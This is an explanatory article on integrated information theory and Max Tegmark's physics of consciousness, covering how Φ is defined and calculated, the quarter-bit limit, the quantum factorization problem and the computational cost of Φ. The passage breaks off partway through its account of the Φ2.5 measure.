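# Max Tegmark on the physics of consciousness and the cost of computing integrated information

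## Integrated information theory and what Φ measures

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has revised several times since. According to IIT, a physical system is conscious to the degree that its parts integrate information into a whole, as measured by a number called Φ (phi). If the theory is right, Φ should be high in an awake brain and low in dreamless sleep. In principle, anyone who knew the workings of an octopus or a machine in enough detail could calculate how conscious it is.

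Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote two papers about Φ. In "Consciousness as a State of Matter" (preprint 2014, journal publication 2015), he redefined Φ for physical systems in general and found limits on how large it can get. In "Improved Measures of Integrated Information" (2016), he argued that nobody can compute Φ as IIT defines it for systems of useful size, and he derived substitutes that take less computation. Both papers take the general idea of Φ from Tononi, but the formulas differ, and some of the disagreement about Φ depends on which formula is used.

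### From experience to physical requirements

IIT grew out of a hypothesis from the late 1990s. Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed that every conscious experience is unified and is one of a vast repertoire of possible experiences, and that the brain activity behind it should show both properties (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026, *Integrated information theory*).

Most research on consciousness starts from the brain and looks for activity that accompanies reports of experience. Tononi works in the other direction. He lists features that every conceivable experience must have, the "axioms", and infers from each one a requirement on the physical system, a "postulate". Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, give the list for the current version of the theory, which in outline runs:

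| Property | Axiom, about experience | Postulate, about the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is experience | Its units must have causes and effects |
| Intrinsicality | An experience exists for itself | The system must have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | An experience is this one and no other | The system's present state must single out a particular past state and next state |
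| Integration | An experience is one whole | The system must do this as a whole, in a way that its separate parts cannot match |
| Exclusion | An experience has definite borders | Among overlapping sets of units, only the most integrated set counts |
| Composition | An experience has structure | Subsets of the units must have their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

A candidate axiom fails if someone can conceive of an experience without it. A sense of self and the flow of time both fail, because people report dreams and drug states without them. If a system meets all the requirements, IIT identifies its experience with its full structure of causes and effects. The shape of that structure determines what the experience is like, and its total amount, Φ, determines how much experience there is.

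The step from the middle column to the right-hand one is what Albantakis and colleagues call an "inference to a good explanation", not a deduction, and it rests on further assumptions, such as that a physical thing exists only if it can affect and be affected. Barrett and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic, concede that exclusion is not obvious from introspection. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson went further in *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014). He was far surer that he was conscious and his toaster was not than he was of any of the postulates, and he could find no derivation of Φ from them in the papers he had read. The second objection is serious because a reader could accept every row of the table and still measure integration with some other number.

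The limited evidence for IIT comes mostly from brain stimulation. Researchers give the brain a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response on the scalp. The response spreads widely and varies from place to place in conscious people, but stays local and uniform in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. An index of this difference now helps doctors assess brain-injured patients. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone would have developed the index without some version of IIT, but they point out that it does not even approximate Φ and that weaker versions of the theory predict the same results.

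### Bits, entropy and cuts

A bit is a variable with two possible values, 0 and 1. It is also the unit of information: learning how a fair coin landed gives you one bit. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. If its possible values have probabilities $p_i$, its entropy in bits is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1, two independent fair coins have 2, and a coin with two heads has 0. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another:

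$$I(A;B) = S(A) + S(B) - S(A,B),$$

where $S(A,B)$ is the entropy of the pair. For two independent coins this is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If someone glues the coins together so that they always match, the pair has only one bit of entropy, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

A transition matrix is a table that gives, for each state of a system, the probability of every possible next state. Two bits have four states (00, 01, 10 and 11), so their matrix has sixteen entries. To obtain the matrix under IIT, one imagines setting the system to each state in turn and recording what follows. Every starting state counts equally, however rarely it occurs. Φ therefore depends on what the system would do in other states as well as on what it is doing, which is why a silent neuron can contribute to it.

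A cut is an imagined division of the system into two parts that no longer affect each other. Each part keeps its own rules, and random noise replaces whatever it used to receive from the other side. With these pieces in place, Tegmark describes every version of Φ as a recipe with two steps:

1. For a given cut, measure how much the two parts affect each other. Tegmark writes this quantity as φ (small phi).
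2. Repeat this for every possible cut and keep the smallest φ. That value is Φ, and Tegmark calls the cut that produces it the "cruelest cut".

### Three circuits with two bits

A simple choice of φ, which Tegmark credits to Barrett and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, takes the information that the whole system's present state gives about its next state and subtracts what each part's present state gives about that part's own next state:

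$$\varphi = I(\text{whole now};\text{whole next}) - I(A\text{ now};A\text{ next}) - I(B\text{ now};B\text{ next}).$$

Two bits, A and B, start out random and independent, and one of three rules updates them. The "hold" rule keeps both values the same. The "copy" rule keeps A's value and gives it to B as well. The "swap" rule exchanges the two values. The table shows where each starting state leads, with A written first.

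| Now | Next under hold | Next under copy | Next under swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 00 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Under hold, the present state determines the next one and no two states lead to the same next state, so the whole system gives 2 bits. But each bit also determines its own next value, which accounts for 1 bit each, so φ = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and the pair is really two separate one-bit systems.

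Under the copy rule, the next state can only be 00 or 11, so the current state of the whole system gives 1 bit of information about the next. A's current value gives 1 bit about its own next value, and B's gives none about its own. So φ = 1 − 1 − 0 = 0.

Under swap, the whole again gives 2 bits, but A's present value doesn't help predict its next value, which comes from B. The same goes for B, whose next value comes from A. So φ = 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. All of the system's information about its own future depends on the two bits together.

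Two bits can be cut in only one way, so φ and Φ are equal. If a third bit, C, holds its value while A and B swap, the whole system gives 3 bits. Separating A from the other two gives φ = 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, but separating C from the swapping pair gives φ = 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so Φ for the three bits is zero. Φ takes the minimum over all cuts because a system that can be divided into independent parts is not a single system. The pair A and B still has Φ = 2, so by the exclusion postulate it counts as a whole and C stays outside it.

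In large systems, choosing the cut with the smallest φ would favour lopsided cuts. A cut that separates one bit from a million can never have a large φ, because a single bit has so little information to share. *Measuring Integrated Information* sets out the usual remedy, which is to divide φ by a factor that allows for the sizes of the parts when choosing the cut, then report the undivided φ for that cut. Aaronson noticed that this leaves Φ undefined when several cuts tie. IIT 4.0 breaks ties by taking the cut with the largest undivided φ.

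### Why influence must run both ways

The "whole minus parts" formula is good for building intuition, but it can go negative. Suppose two bits each hold their value over time and start out equal instead of independent. The whole then gives only 1 bit of information and each part still gives 1, so φ = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Tegmark uses this result to argue that the formula is hard to interpret.

φ also doesn't rule out all one-way systems. It is zero under copy, but not when A keeps its value and B becomes the XOR of A and B, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No information travels from B to A in this system, but the whole gives 2 bits, A gives 1 about itself, and B alone gives none, so φ = 2 − 1 − 0 = 1.

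IIT's own measures since version 3.0 give zero for both the copy circuit and this XOR circuit, because they allow cuts in a single direction, such as one that severs only the influence of B on A. Neither circuit has any such influence, so the cut changes nothing and the smallest φ is zero. Only the swap circuit still has a φ above zero. *System Integrated Information* (2023) explains that each part of a conscious system must be affected by the rest of the system and able to affect it. Tegmark gives the example of the light-sensitive cells of the eye. If they send signals to the brain and receive none back, they belong to the outside world from the point of view of the conscious system.

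Under integrated information theory (IIT), a feed-forward system, in which influence runs only one way, has a Φ of zero however large or capable it is. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) includes this consequence in the theory and describes a feed-forward network that does the same job as a conscious system with feedback but experiences nothing. This part of IIT matters most for machines because it makes consciousness depend on how a device is built, not on how it behaves.

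### How the versions differ

Versions 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 all compare the intact system with a cut one, using the cut that makes the least difference, but they measure that difference in different ways.

Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, presented what is now called IIT 2.0. It considers only causes, measuring how much better the present state of the whole system narrows down the previous state than the parts do separately. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log_2(p_i/q_i)$, which is the number of bits lost when the distribution $q$ obtained from the parts is used in place of the true distribution $p$ obtained from the whole.

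Version 3.0, which Oizumi and colleagues published in May 2014, measures both causes and effects and takes the smaller of the two values. It also replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that probability must be moved, like piles of earth, to turn one distribution into the other. For strings of bits, the distance between two states is the number of bits that must be flipped. If the whole system is certain to be in state 000, a prediction that it is certainly in 001 is off by 1, and a prediction that it is certainly in 111 is off by 3. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the smaller error from the larger one. Version 3.0 also applies the comparison to every subset of the system's units, which greatly increases the computation needed to find Φ.

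Version 4.0 changes the measure again. It picks out the single cause and the single effect that the present state most strongly specifies. On the effect side, with $p$ for that effect's probability in the intact system and $p_{\text{cut}}$ for its probability after the cut, the formula is

$$\varphi = p \,\log_2 \frac{p}{p_{\text{cut}}} .$$

If the effect is certain in the intact system and the cut lowers its probability to 1/2, φ is 1. If the cut lowers the probability from 1/2 to 1/4, the ratio is the same but φ is only 0.5, because the effect was less likely in the intact system. A similar formula covers causes, and φ is the smaller of the two results. Cuts may now divide a system into more than two parts.

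IIT 4.0 also changes the notation. Lowercase φ for the whole system determines which set of units is conscious, while Φ is the sum of the φ values of all the components in that set's cause-effect structure. Elsewhere in the debate, and in Tegmark's papers, Φ means the value at the "cruelest cut".

Albantakis and colleagues say that the new measure is the only one that fits the postulates, which would answer part of Aaronson's complaint about the missing derivation. But *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, a paper from April 2026, starts from the 4.0 definition and adds a term for the range of states a system makes available to itself.

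### The order of events

Tegmark's first preprint on integrated information came out in January 2014, before version 3.0 of the theory was published. It defines Φ as the mutual information between two parts of a system, divided where that information is smallest (the "cruelest cut"). Its limits on Φ therefore may not apply to Tononi's measure.

In May 2014 Aaronson published *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, after Tegmark had challenged him to support his doubts about IIT with a calculation. Aaronson used a definition of Φ older than the one in IIT 3.0. It adds up the influence in each direction. The two definitions differ even for two bits, where Aaronson's gives the copy circuit a value of 1 and version 3.0 gives it zero. Tononi replied the following week with a 14-page essay. He noted that Aaronson had not used version 3.0, but he did not rely on this objection, because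 he accepted that IIT counts some very simple networks of logic gates as conscious. Aaronson answered the essay in a second post.

Tegmark's second paper, from November 2016, covers the measures of versions 2.0 and 3.0 along with many alternatives. Its criticism about computing time applies most strongly to 3.0. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) published the final text of version 4.0 in October 2023, too late for any of these exchanges. The most recent statements about computers from Tononi's group, including those in *Upper bounds for integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024), use version 4.0.

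## Tegmark's physical conditions for conscious matter

In *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, Tegmark (2015) assumes that a brain is conscious and a pillow is not, though both are made of the same kinds of particles, and asks which property of the arrangement makes the difference. He sets aside why any arrangement of particles should feel like anything. He wants a test that an outsider could apply to the moving particles alone, without first deciding which of them represent information. IIT starts from bits, but the laws of physics don't specify that the charge in a memory chip, or the sodium ions in a neuron, represent a bit.

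### From memory to perceptronium

Physicists distinguish solids, liquids and gases by a few measurable properties, such as viscosity and compressibility. Tegmark conjectures that conscious matter is another such state, and he builds up to it from two simpler ones. The first is memory, a substance with many long-lived states that are easy to change. A gold ring can hold an engraved name for years, but a name traced on a pond disappears within a second. The second is "computronium", the most general substance that can process information as a computer does. Its next state must depend in some complicated way on its present one. "Perceptronium" is the most general substance that has subjective experience, and its information must also form a unified whole.

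| State of matter | Many long-lived states? | Information integrated? | Easily written? | Complex dynamics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | No | No | No | Yes |
| Solid | Yes | No | No | No |
| Memory | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Computer | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Consciousness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

From this comparison he draws four conditions that a conscious system must meet:

- Information: it can store a substantial amount of information.
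- Dynamics: it can process a substantial amount of information.
- Independence: forces from within, more than forces from outside, determine what it does.
- Integration: it does not consist of nearly independent parts.

All four conditions are conjectures, and Tegmark does not think that meeting them is enough to make a system conscious. In *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014), a *New Scientist* article with the same title as the paper, he compares them to low compressibility, which every liquid has but which does not by itself make something a liquid. Most of the paper examines whether known physics lets a system meet all four conditions at once, which turns out to be surprisingly hard.

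### How much a classical system can integrate

Written out, Tegmark's Φ, the mutual information at the cruelest cut, is

$$\Phi = \min_{\text{cuts}}\,\big[\,S(A) + S(B) - S(A,B)\,\big].$$

Tegmark lists two differences between his Φ and Tononi's original measure. His also applies to quantum systems, and it grows with the size of the system, whereas he reads Tononi's as something like an average per bit. A third difference, more important here, is that Tegmark's Φ describes a system at a single instant, so it measures correlation rather than influence. In the swap circuit from the previous section, two random bits keep exchanging values. The bits are independent at any instant, so Tegmark's Φ is 0, although each bit completely determines the other's next value. Two bits that start out equal and never change have a Φ of 1, although neither affects the other.

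His first example is the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet. It consists of a grid of n spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. At very high temperatures the spins are random and Φ is 0. Near absolute zero they all point the same way, so any one of them reveals the rest and Φ is 1 bit. In between, the spins form patches, and each patch that straddles the cut contributes about one bit. If the cut must divide the grid into equal halves, the cheapest one is a straight line √n spins long. Φ therefore peaks at roughly √n bits, or about 50 for Tegmark's grid of 50 by 50. (For a three-dimensional magnet he gives n^(1/3), but the same reasoning leads to n^(2/3), the number of spins along a flat cut through a cube.)

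The peak lies near the critical temperature, where the magnet passes from disorder to order. Tegmark speculates that the conscious part of the brain also operates near such a transition. An epileptic seizure, in which huge numbers of neurons fire together, would then resemble the frozen magnet.

For a large magnet, √n is a tiny fraction of the n bits the spins could store. Error-correcting codes do much better. A code is a list of permitted bit strings, chosen so that someone who loses part of a string can work out the missing part from the rest. The parts therefore carry information about each other. To turn a code into matter, Tegmark imagines a system whose lowest-energy states are exactly the permitted strings. When cold, the system is equally likely to be in any of them.

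The Hamming(8,4) code has 16 strings of eight bits, and any two of them differ in at least four places. The whole system has an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Any three bits can vary freely, but the other five determine them, so cutting off three bits gives Φ = 3 + 4 − 4 = 3. An even split gives only Φ = 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 for the least favourable choice of four bits, because each half then has an entropy of 3 bits.

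Longer codes can come close to the theoretical maximum even with randomly chosen strings, if the number of strings is right. With very few strings, there is little information to share. If all 2ⁿ strings are allowed, the bits are independent and Φ is 0. About 2^(n/2) strings is best. Each half of the system then has an entropy of nearly n/2, as does the whole, so Φ approaches n/2 + n/2 − n/2 = n/2. Roughly half of the bits carry information, and the other half integrate it.

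However, a random code has no pattern, so a physical system that implements it needs a separate specification for every permitted string. For the roughly 10¹¹ neurons of a human brain, the number of bits in that specification would have more than ten billion digits. This far exceeds the number of particles in the universe, which is about 10⁸⁹. Real brains and particles follow far simpler rules, which mostly involve interactions between two units at a time.

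### The integration paradox

Tegmark estimates what a brain could achieve with such rules by using the Hopfield network, a model of memory in which neurons interact in pairs. The network settles into one of a limited number of stable patterns, called attractors, each of which is a stored memory. If the network learns by strengthening the links between neurons that are active together, n neurons support at most about 0.14n attractors. The information in the network's state is the logarithm of that number. Tegmark rounds log₂(0.14n) to log₂ n and gets 37 bits for 10¹¹ neurons. Keeping the factor of 0.14 gives 34. Either figure is an upper limit on Φ, whereas a random code with the same number of neurons would reach about 50 billion bits.

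Thirty-seven bits is enough for a few words of text, while a conscious experience seems to hold far more. Tegmark calls this the integration paradox and sees three ways out:

1. The brain encodes conscious information more cleverly than a Hopfield network does.
2. Experience contains much less information than it seems to.
3. The definition of integrated information is wrong or needs a further principle.

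The second has some support. Tegmark cites estimates that the senses send the brain about 10 million bits per second and that people are aware of only 10 to 50 of them. The first is also hard to dismiss on classical grounds, because the figure of 37 bits comes from one simple model of memory. Tegmark leaves open whether another network of the same size could integrate much more.

### The quarter-bit limit

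So far, a cut has meant sorting a fixed set of bits into two groups, but a quantum system has no fixed set of bits. Physicists can describe its state in infinitely many bases, each a different set of mutually exclusive reference states, and each basis gives new ways to define two parts. Since quantum mechanics treats all bases as equally valid, Tegmark searches all of them for the cruelest cut.

A Bell pair is two quantum bits (qubits) in a state of maximum entanglement. Each qubit on its own is completely random and has an entropy of 1 bit, but the pair as a whole is in one definite state and has an entropy of 0. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits, twice what two classical bits can share. But one can also choose a basis whose first state is the Bell state, and label the four basis states 00, 01, 10 and 11. The pair is then in state 00. Both of the newly defined qubits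 are certain to be 0, so they share no information and Φ = 0.

Relabelling also reduces Φ to 0 for two perfectly correlated classical bits. If 00 and 11 each have a probability of 1/2, relabelling 11 as 01 makes the first bit always 0 and the second one random.

Some states do resist every relabelling. Tegmark relies on a theorem by Jevtic, Jennings and Rudolph, which implies that one cruelest cut always lies in a basis where the quantum state reduces to a plain list of probabilities. It is then enough to try each way of arranging the list in a table, with the states of part A as rows and those of part B as columns. For the probabilities 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, one arrangement is:

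| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A = 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

Moving the zero to another cell only renames the states, so every arrangement gives the same answer. A is 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, which gives it an entropy of 0.918 bits, and the same holds for B. The whole has three equally likely states and an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585. Hence

$$\Phi = 0.918 + 0.918 - 1.585 \approx 0.25 .$$

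According to Tegmark's calculations, no quantum state of any size exceeds this limit. When the cut divides the system evenly, the maximum falls as the system grows, to 0.17 bits for four qubits and 0.04 bits for twenty. He used a numerical search to find the form of the states that reach the maximum, and he backs it with an informal argument, so the limit is well supported but not proved.

If the quarter-bit limit holds, a better code cannot resolve the integration paradox. Nor can assuming that people experience only a little information at a time, since even 10 bits is far above the limit. Tegmark concludes that the definition needs changing or supplementing. The problem is probably that it allows cuts in any basis. In the Bell example, each of the new qubits is spread over both of the original particles. If the two particles must be treated as the parts, the pair keeps its 2 bits and the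 quarter-bit limit disappears. Tononi's measures start from fixed units, so the limit does not apply to them.

### Why maximum independence stops all change

Tegmark next looks for the parts in the laws of motion. A system's Hamiltonian is the mathematical object that gives its energy and so fixes how it changes in time. For any division into two parts, it splits into three terms:

$$H = H_1 + H_2 + H_3 ,$$

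where H₁ and H₂ belong to one part each and H₃ is the interaction between them. In an atom of deuterium (heavy hydrogen), the interaction between the nucleus and the electron involves about 100,000 times less energy than the forces inside the nucleus. Someone who had never heard of nuclei or electrons could discover them by searching the equation for a division with a small H₃. Tegmark hoped that the same search, repeated on the Hamiltonian of the whole world, would recover the familiar hierarchy of objects, from particles to ice cubes to galaxies.

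He proves that H₃ is always smallest when the states that define the parts are energy eigenstates, which are states with one exact energy. Suppose a system has four such states, with energies 0, 1, 2 and 3. One can describe it as two qubits, the first contributing 0 or 2 to the energy and the second 0 or 1. These contributions add up to all four energies without any interaction, so the qubits are independent. A vibrating object with evenly spaced energies splits up in the same way, much as a whole number splits into binary digits, but people don't perceive a vibrating string as a collection of independent two-state parts.

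In most systems some interaction H₃ remains, and through it the rest of the world in effect keeps measuring each part. This measurement destroys superpositions of the states being measured, a process called decoherence. In this division, those states are the part's own energy eigenstates, each of which has one exact energy and looks the same forever. A quantum system changes only if it is in a superposition of different energies, so decoherence drives every part towards a condition in which nothing happens. Tegmark calls this the quantum Zeno paradox, after the effect in which constant observation can keep a quantum system from changing. A world divided into maximally independent objects does not change, so the independence condition conflicts with the dynamics condition.

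### Autonomy as a compromise

A thrown baseball shows that the two conditions can coexist. Air molecules constantly measure its position, but its motion depends on its momentum, so the measurements do not stop it. The ball has a nearly definite position at each moment as it moves, so there is almost no superposition of positions to destroy.

Tegmark calls the combination of dynamics and independence "autonomy", and measures it as a ratio of two times:

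$$A = \frac{\tau_{\text{ind}}}{\tau_{\text{dyn}}} .$$

The dynamical time, τ_dyn, is roughly how long the system takes to perform one elementary operation, such as flipping a bit. The independence time, τ_ind, is how long it takes to exchange significant information with its surroundings. A highly autonomous system performs many operations before its surroundings significantly affect it.

In Tegmark's main example, a system of b qubits with evenly spaced energies interacts with one outside qubit. As b grows, the dynamical time shrinks in proportion to 2^(−b) and the independence time grows in proportion to 2^(2b). Autonomy therefore grows as 2^(3b), or about eightfold with each added qubit, even though the interaction is not weak.

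This removes the conflict, but autonomy is fairly easy to achieve. Tegmark shows that for any Hamiltonian and any division into two parts, some states make the parts perfectly independent. He also notes that clocks and diesel generators are highly autonomous, although they store little information. Requiring autonomy can therefore rule out some systems, but it does little to identify the conscious ones.

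It also leaves the problem of the quarter-bit limit unsolved. In the magazine article, Tegmark wrote that the dynamics principle gets around the limit because a conscious system must integrate its processing and not just its stored information. The journal version, published a year later, has no calculation of how much processing a quantum system can integrate, and it still lists the integration paradox as an open problem.

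### The quantum factorization problem

All of these difficulties arise because a system can be divided into parts in different ways. Physicists call the set of a system's possible quantum states its Hilbert space, and a division of that space into parts is a factorization. Light in a room, for example, can be described as regions of space that pass signals to each other, or as a set of independent waves, each with its own wavelength. The two factorizations are mathematically equivalent, but people perceive only the first. The quantum factorization problem, as Tegmark calls it, is to explain why. He hopes the answer is that conscious observers perceive the factorization that makes them integrated and autonomous. A theory of consciousness would then help explain why the world looks as it does.

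Tegmark states in his conclusions that he has not solved the problem, and he does not claim to have explained consciousness. He has proved the theorem about energy eigenstates, and he names three obstacles to going further. First, the best factorization depends on the state of the world, since a clock that stood elsewhere would occupy a different part of space, but finding the robust states requires a factorization. Second, the freedom to choose a basis makes almost everything separable. Third, it is unclear when to choose the factorization. If one picks the best factorization afresh at every moment, its changes can cancel the changes in the world, but picking it only once makes a single moment special for no reason.

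Tegmark suspects that the third obstacle can be overcome by considering observers, who update their description of the world whenever they learn something. But that requires a way to distinguish the observer from everything else, which is again a choice of factorization.

### Later attempts to find the parts

Carroll and Singh's *Quantum Mereology* (2020) addresses the factorization problem without linking it to consciousness. They look for the division into a system and its environment in which the system behaves most like an everyday object. For each candidate division, they find the property of the system, such as position, that the environment comes closest to measuring cleanly. They then start the system with a nearly definite value of that property and calculate how fast the system becomes entangled with its environment and how fast the value spreads out. The best division is the one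 for which the larger of these two rates is smallest. Carroll and Singh cite Tegmark's theorem as a reason not to simply minimize the interaction. Their method requires the sizes of the two parts to be set in advance, and they find that a typical Hamiltonian has no division that behaves classically.

The physicist Cristi Stoica raises a more basic objection, that the Hamiltonian and the quantum state don't contain enough information to fix the parts. *No change in Hilbert space fundamentalism* (Stoica, 2026) gives a short proof. The proof assumes that the Hamiltonian and the state describe the world completely, so that descriptions differing only in the choice of basis describe the same world. The passage of time changes the state but not the Hamiltonian, and mathematically it is just another change of basis. Today's description and tomorrow's must then describe the same world, so no rule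 based only on the Hamiltonian and the state can give different answers on the two days. A rule that picks out a single factorization therefore cannot account for change, while a rule that allows several requires someone to choose among them by hand. Stoica had reached the same dilemma with a much longer argument in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021).

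The dispute continues. In 2025 Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio constructed a unique factorization and offered it as a counterexample. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, replied that they obtain it by fixing a set of quantities that describe entanglement. If those quantities stay fixed, the construction contradicts the observation that entanglement changes. If they vary in just the right way, or if someone sets them at one chosen moment, the factorization has been assumed rather than derived. Tegmark had written that if the problem turned out to be ill-posed, physics must need some further structure, perhaps one that encodes space. Stoica's argument is strong evidence for that possibility and closely matches Tegmark's own worry about time.

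Quantum versions of IIT avoid the problem by taking the system's division into parts as given. Zanardi, Tomka and Campos Venuti (2018), in *Towards Quantum Integrated Information Theory*, studied networks of interacting quantum systems. They found phases in which Φ is zero and others in which it grows exponentially with the size of the network. Such values can far exceed a quarter of a bit, though their Φ is a different quantity. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023), in *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism*, extended part of the version 4.0 formalism to small quantum systems such as quantum logic gates, including entangled ones. They leave open whether IIT as a theory of consciousness is compatible with quantum mechanics.

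The neuroscientist Adam Barrett would replace the parts with continuous fields, which modern physics uses to describe the world. In *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics*, Barrett (2014) proposed that consciousness arises from information intrinsic to those fields, above all the electromagnetic field, and that neurons matter because they maintain a complex field. The proposal does not require quantum effects, but it still lacks a formula for Φ. According to the review *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time*, IIT's creators accepted Barrett's criticism but not his remedy, and noted that space and time may turn out to be discrete at the smallest scale.

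Barrett and colleagues added in 2026 that even fixed parts would not be enough to define Φ for a brain. IIT's formulas require the probability of each next state given the present state alone. In most workable descriptions of a brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formulas have no unique result. Continuous quantities such as a neuron's voltage are a separate problem, because IIT treats all starting states as equally likely, which is impossible for a quantity without firm limits. Researchers have so far calculated Φ only for small model systems of simple units that update in steps.

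## Why Φ is costly to compute, and Tegmark's cheaper measures

Even for simple on-off units that update in steps, Φ soon takes too long to calculate as more units are added. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark tries to solve this by replacing Φ with quantities that are easier to compute. Φ is hard to compute for several separate reasons, and his shortcuts remove only some of them.

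### Where the cost comes from

A system of b bits has 2^b states, and its transition matrix has a row and a column for each one. Ten bits have 1,024 states and a matrix of about a million entries, which a laptop can handle. But each added bit doubles the number of states and quadruples the size of the matrix. A system of 300 bits has more states than the universe has particles. Computing Φ also requires knowing the matrix's entries. They can be worked out from a circuit's design, but nobody can put a brain into every possible state and record which state follows.

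The number of cuts also grows exponentially. There are 2^(b−1) − 1 ways to divide b bits into two parts, or 511 for ten bits. In his conclusions, Tegmark mistakenly puts the number at about 2^(2^b), which would be about 10^308 for ten bits, and calls the total computing time "doubly exponential". Earlier in the paper he correctly gives roughly 2^n cuts for n elements, but here he uses the number of states for n instead of the number of bits. Computing a simple measure actually takes about 2^(b−1) × 4^b steps, one for each matrix entry in each cut. That is roughly half a billion steps for ten bits, and it grows eightfold with each further bit.

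Considering only cuts into equal halves doesn't help much. It reduces the 511 cuts to 126, but 100 units still have about 5 × 10^28 equal cuts. (*Measuring Integrated Information* states that this number grows only as n², which is far too low.)

Version 3.0 of IIT makes Φ slower to compute in two further ways, one of which is its use of the earth mover's distance. To find the least work needed to move the probability from one distribution to the other, a computer must solve an optimisation problem for each comparison, and the time this takes grows faster than the square of the number of states.

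The other is a search over subsets. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) describes the search step by step for the software of the same name, the standard program for calculating Φ. The program pairs every subset of units with every subset that it might affect or be affected by. Ten units have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so there are more than a million pairs. Each pair can be divided in many ways, the largest in over half a million. The program then cuts the whole system and repeats the analysis for each cut. Finally, it repeats all of this for every smaller group of units that might be the conscious one.

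Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) report in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* that PyPhi's running time for version 3.0 grows as n·53^n for n units. Going from ten units to twenty therefore multiplies the running time by about 3.5 × 10^17. They put the practical limit at 10 to 12 units, unless the system has special features that simplify the calculation.

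Version 4.0 counts "relations", or overlaps between the causes and effects of different subsets, and their number can grow doubly exponentially. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi note that N units can have up to 2^(2^N − 1) − 1 relations, which is 32,767 for four units and about two billion for five. A formula gives the sum of the relations' φ values without listing them all, so they do not make the total computation time doubly exponential.

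### How 420 measures become six

Tegmark's starting point is that if two parts do not affect each other, the transition matrix of the whole splits exactly into two smaller matrices, one for each part. If they do affect each other, one can still approximate the large matrix by two separate ones, and the error of the best approximation shows how integrated the system is. To turn this into a formula, one has to make four choices:

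| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| How to obtain the two separate matrices | Replace the other part's input with uniform noise, or with noise that follows its actual frequencies; or fit the matrices in one of three ways | 5 |
| Which states to compare | Present and next state together; next state of the whole; next state of one part; past state of one part | 4 |
| What to assume about the present state | Unknown; unknown, with no correlation between the parts; known | 3 |
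| How to measure the error | Kullback-Leibler divergence, earth mover's distance or one of five others | 7 |

That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 420 measures, but most are zero, undefined or duplicates. Two of the three ways of fitting the matrices are identical. The third fits them to the present state alone and gives zero for every deterministic system, because knowing the present state leaves no uncertainty about the future. Some of the remaining measures are unsuitable because they can be positive even when the parts are independent.

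Tegmark selects six favourite measures, including the one from version 3.0 of integrated information theory. He does not claim that his criteria identify a single best measure, and he leaves open whether a few axioms could. His list of 420 measures is also incomplete, because it covers only those that compare the whole with a product of its parts.

### φ^M and Φ2.5

The simplest of the favourites is φ^M, where M stands for Markov, the mathematician after whom such step-by-step processes are named. Tegmark takes the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the error and proves that the best separate matrix for each part is the one an observer would record by watching that part alone. The error then reduces to

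$$\varphi^M = I(x^A; x^B) - I(x_0^A; x_0^B).$$

Here $x_0^A$ is the present state of part A, and $x^A$ is its present and next states together. φ^M is the information that the two parts' histories share, minus the information that the parts shared at the start. In the swap circuit, where two random bits exchange values, both histories contain the same two bits in opposite orders. The histories share 2 bits of information and the parts shared none at the start, so φ^M = 2.

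φ^M also shows what goes wrong with the "whole minus parts" formula of Barrett and Seth, which can be negative. The two are related by

$$\varphi^B = \varphi^M - I(x_1^A; x_1^B),$$

where $x_1$ is the next state. For two bits that start out equal and never change, the Barrett–Seth formula gives −1 because it subtracts their one shared bit twice. With φ^M, the histories share 1 bit and the starting states share 1 bit, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be for two bits that do not affect each other. *Measuring Integrated Information* offers another reading of the negative values, as a sign that the parts carry redundant information.

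However, φ^M can be positive when neither part affects the other. Suppose two bits are both 0, and a coin toss outside the system then sets both to 0 or both to 1. The bits' histories now share 1 bit of information and their starting states shared none, so φ^M = 1. But the present state contains no information about the next one, and neither bit has affected the other. Tegmark calls it debatable whether this counts as integration, since the same information has flowed into both parts. It should not count in a theory based on causes and effects within a system.

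φ^M is also 1 for the copy circuit, in which influence runs only one way. IIT requires zero there, and Φ2.5 is meant to provide it. The name reflects a mixture of versions 2.0 and 3.0. To calculate it, one takes the present state as known, replaces whatever part A receives from part B with uniform noise, and measures how many bits this costs in predicting A's next state. One then does the same for A's past state and keeps the smaller result:

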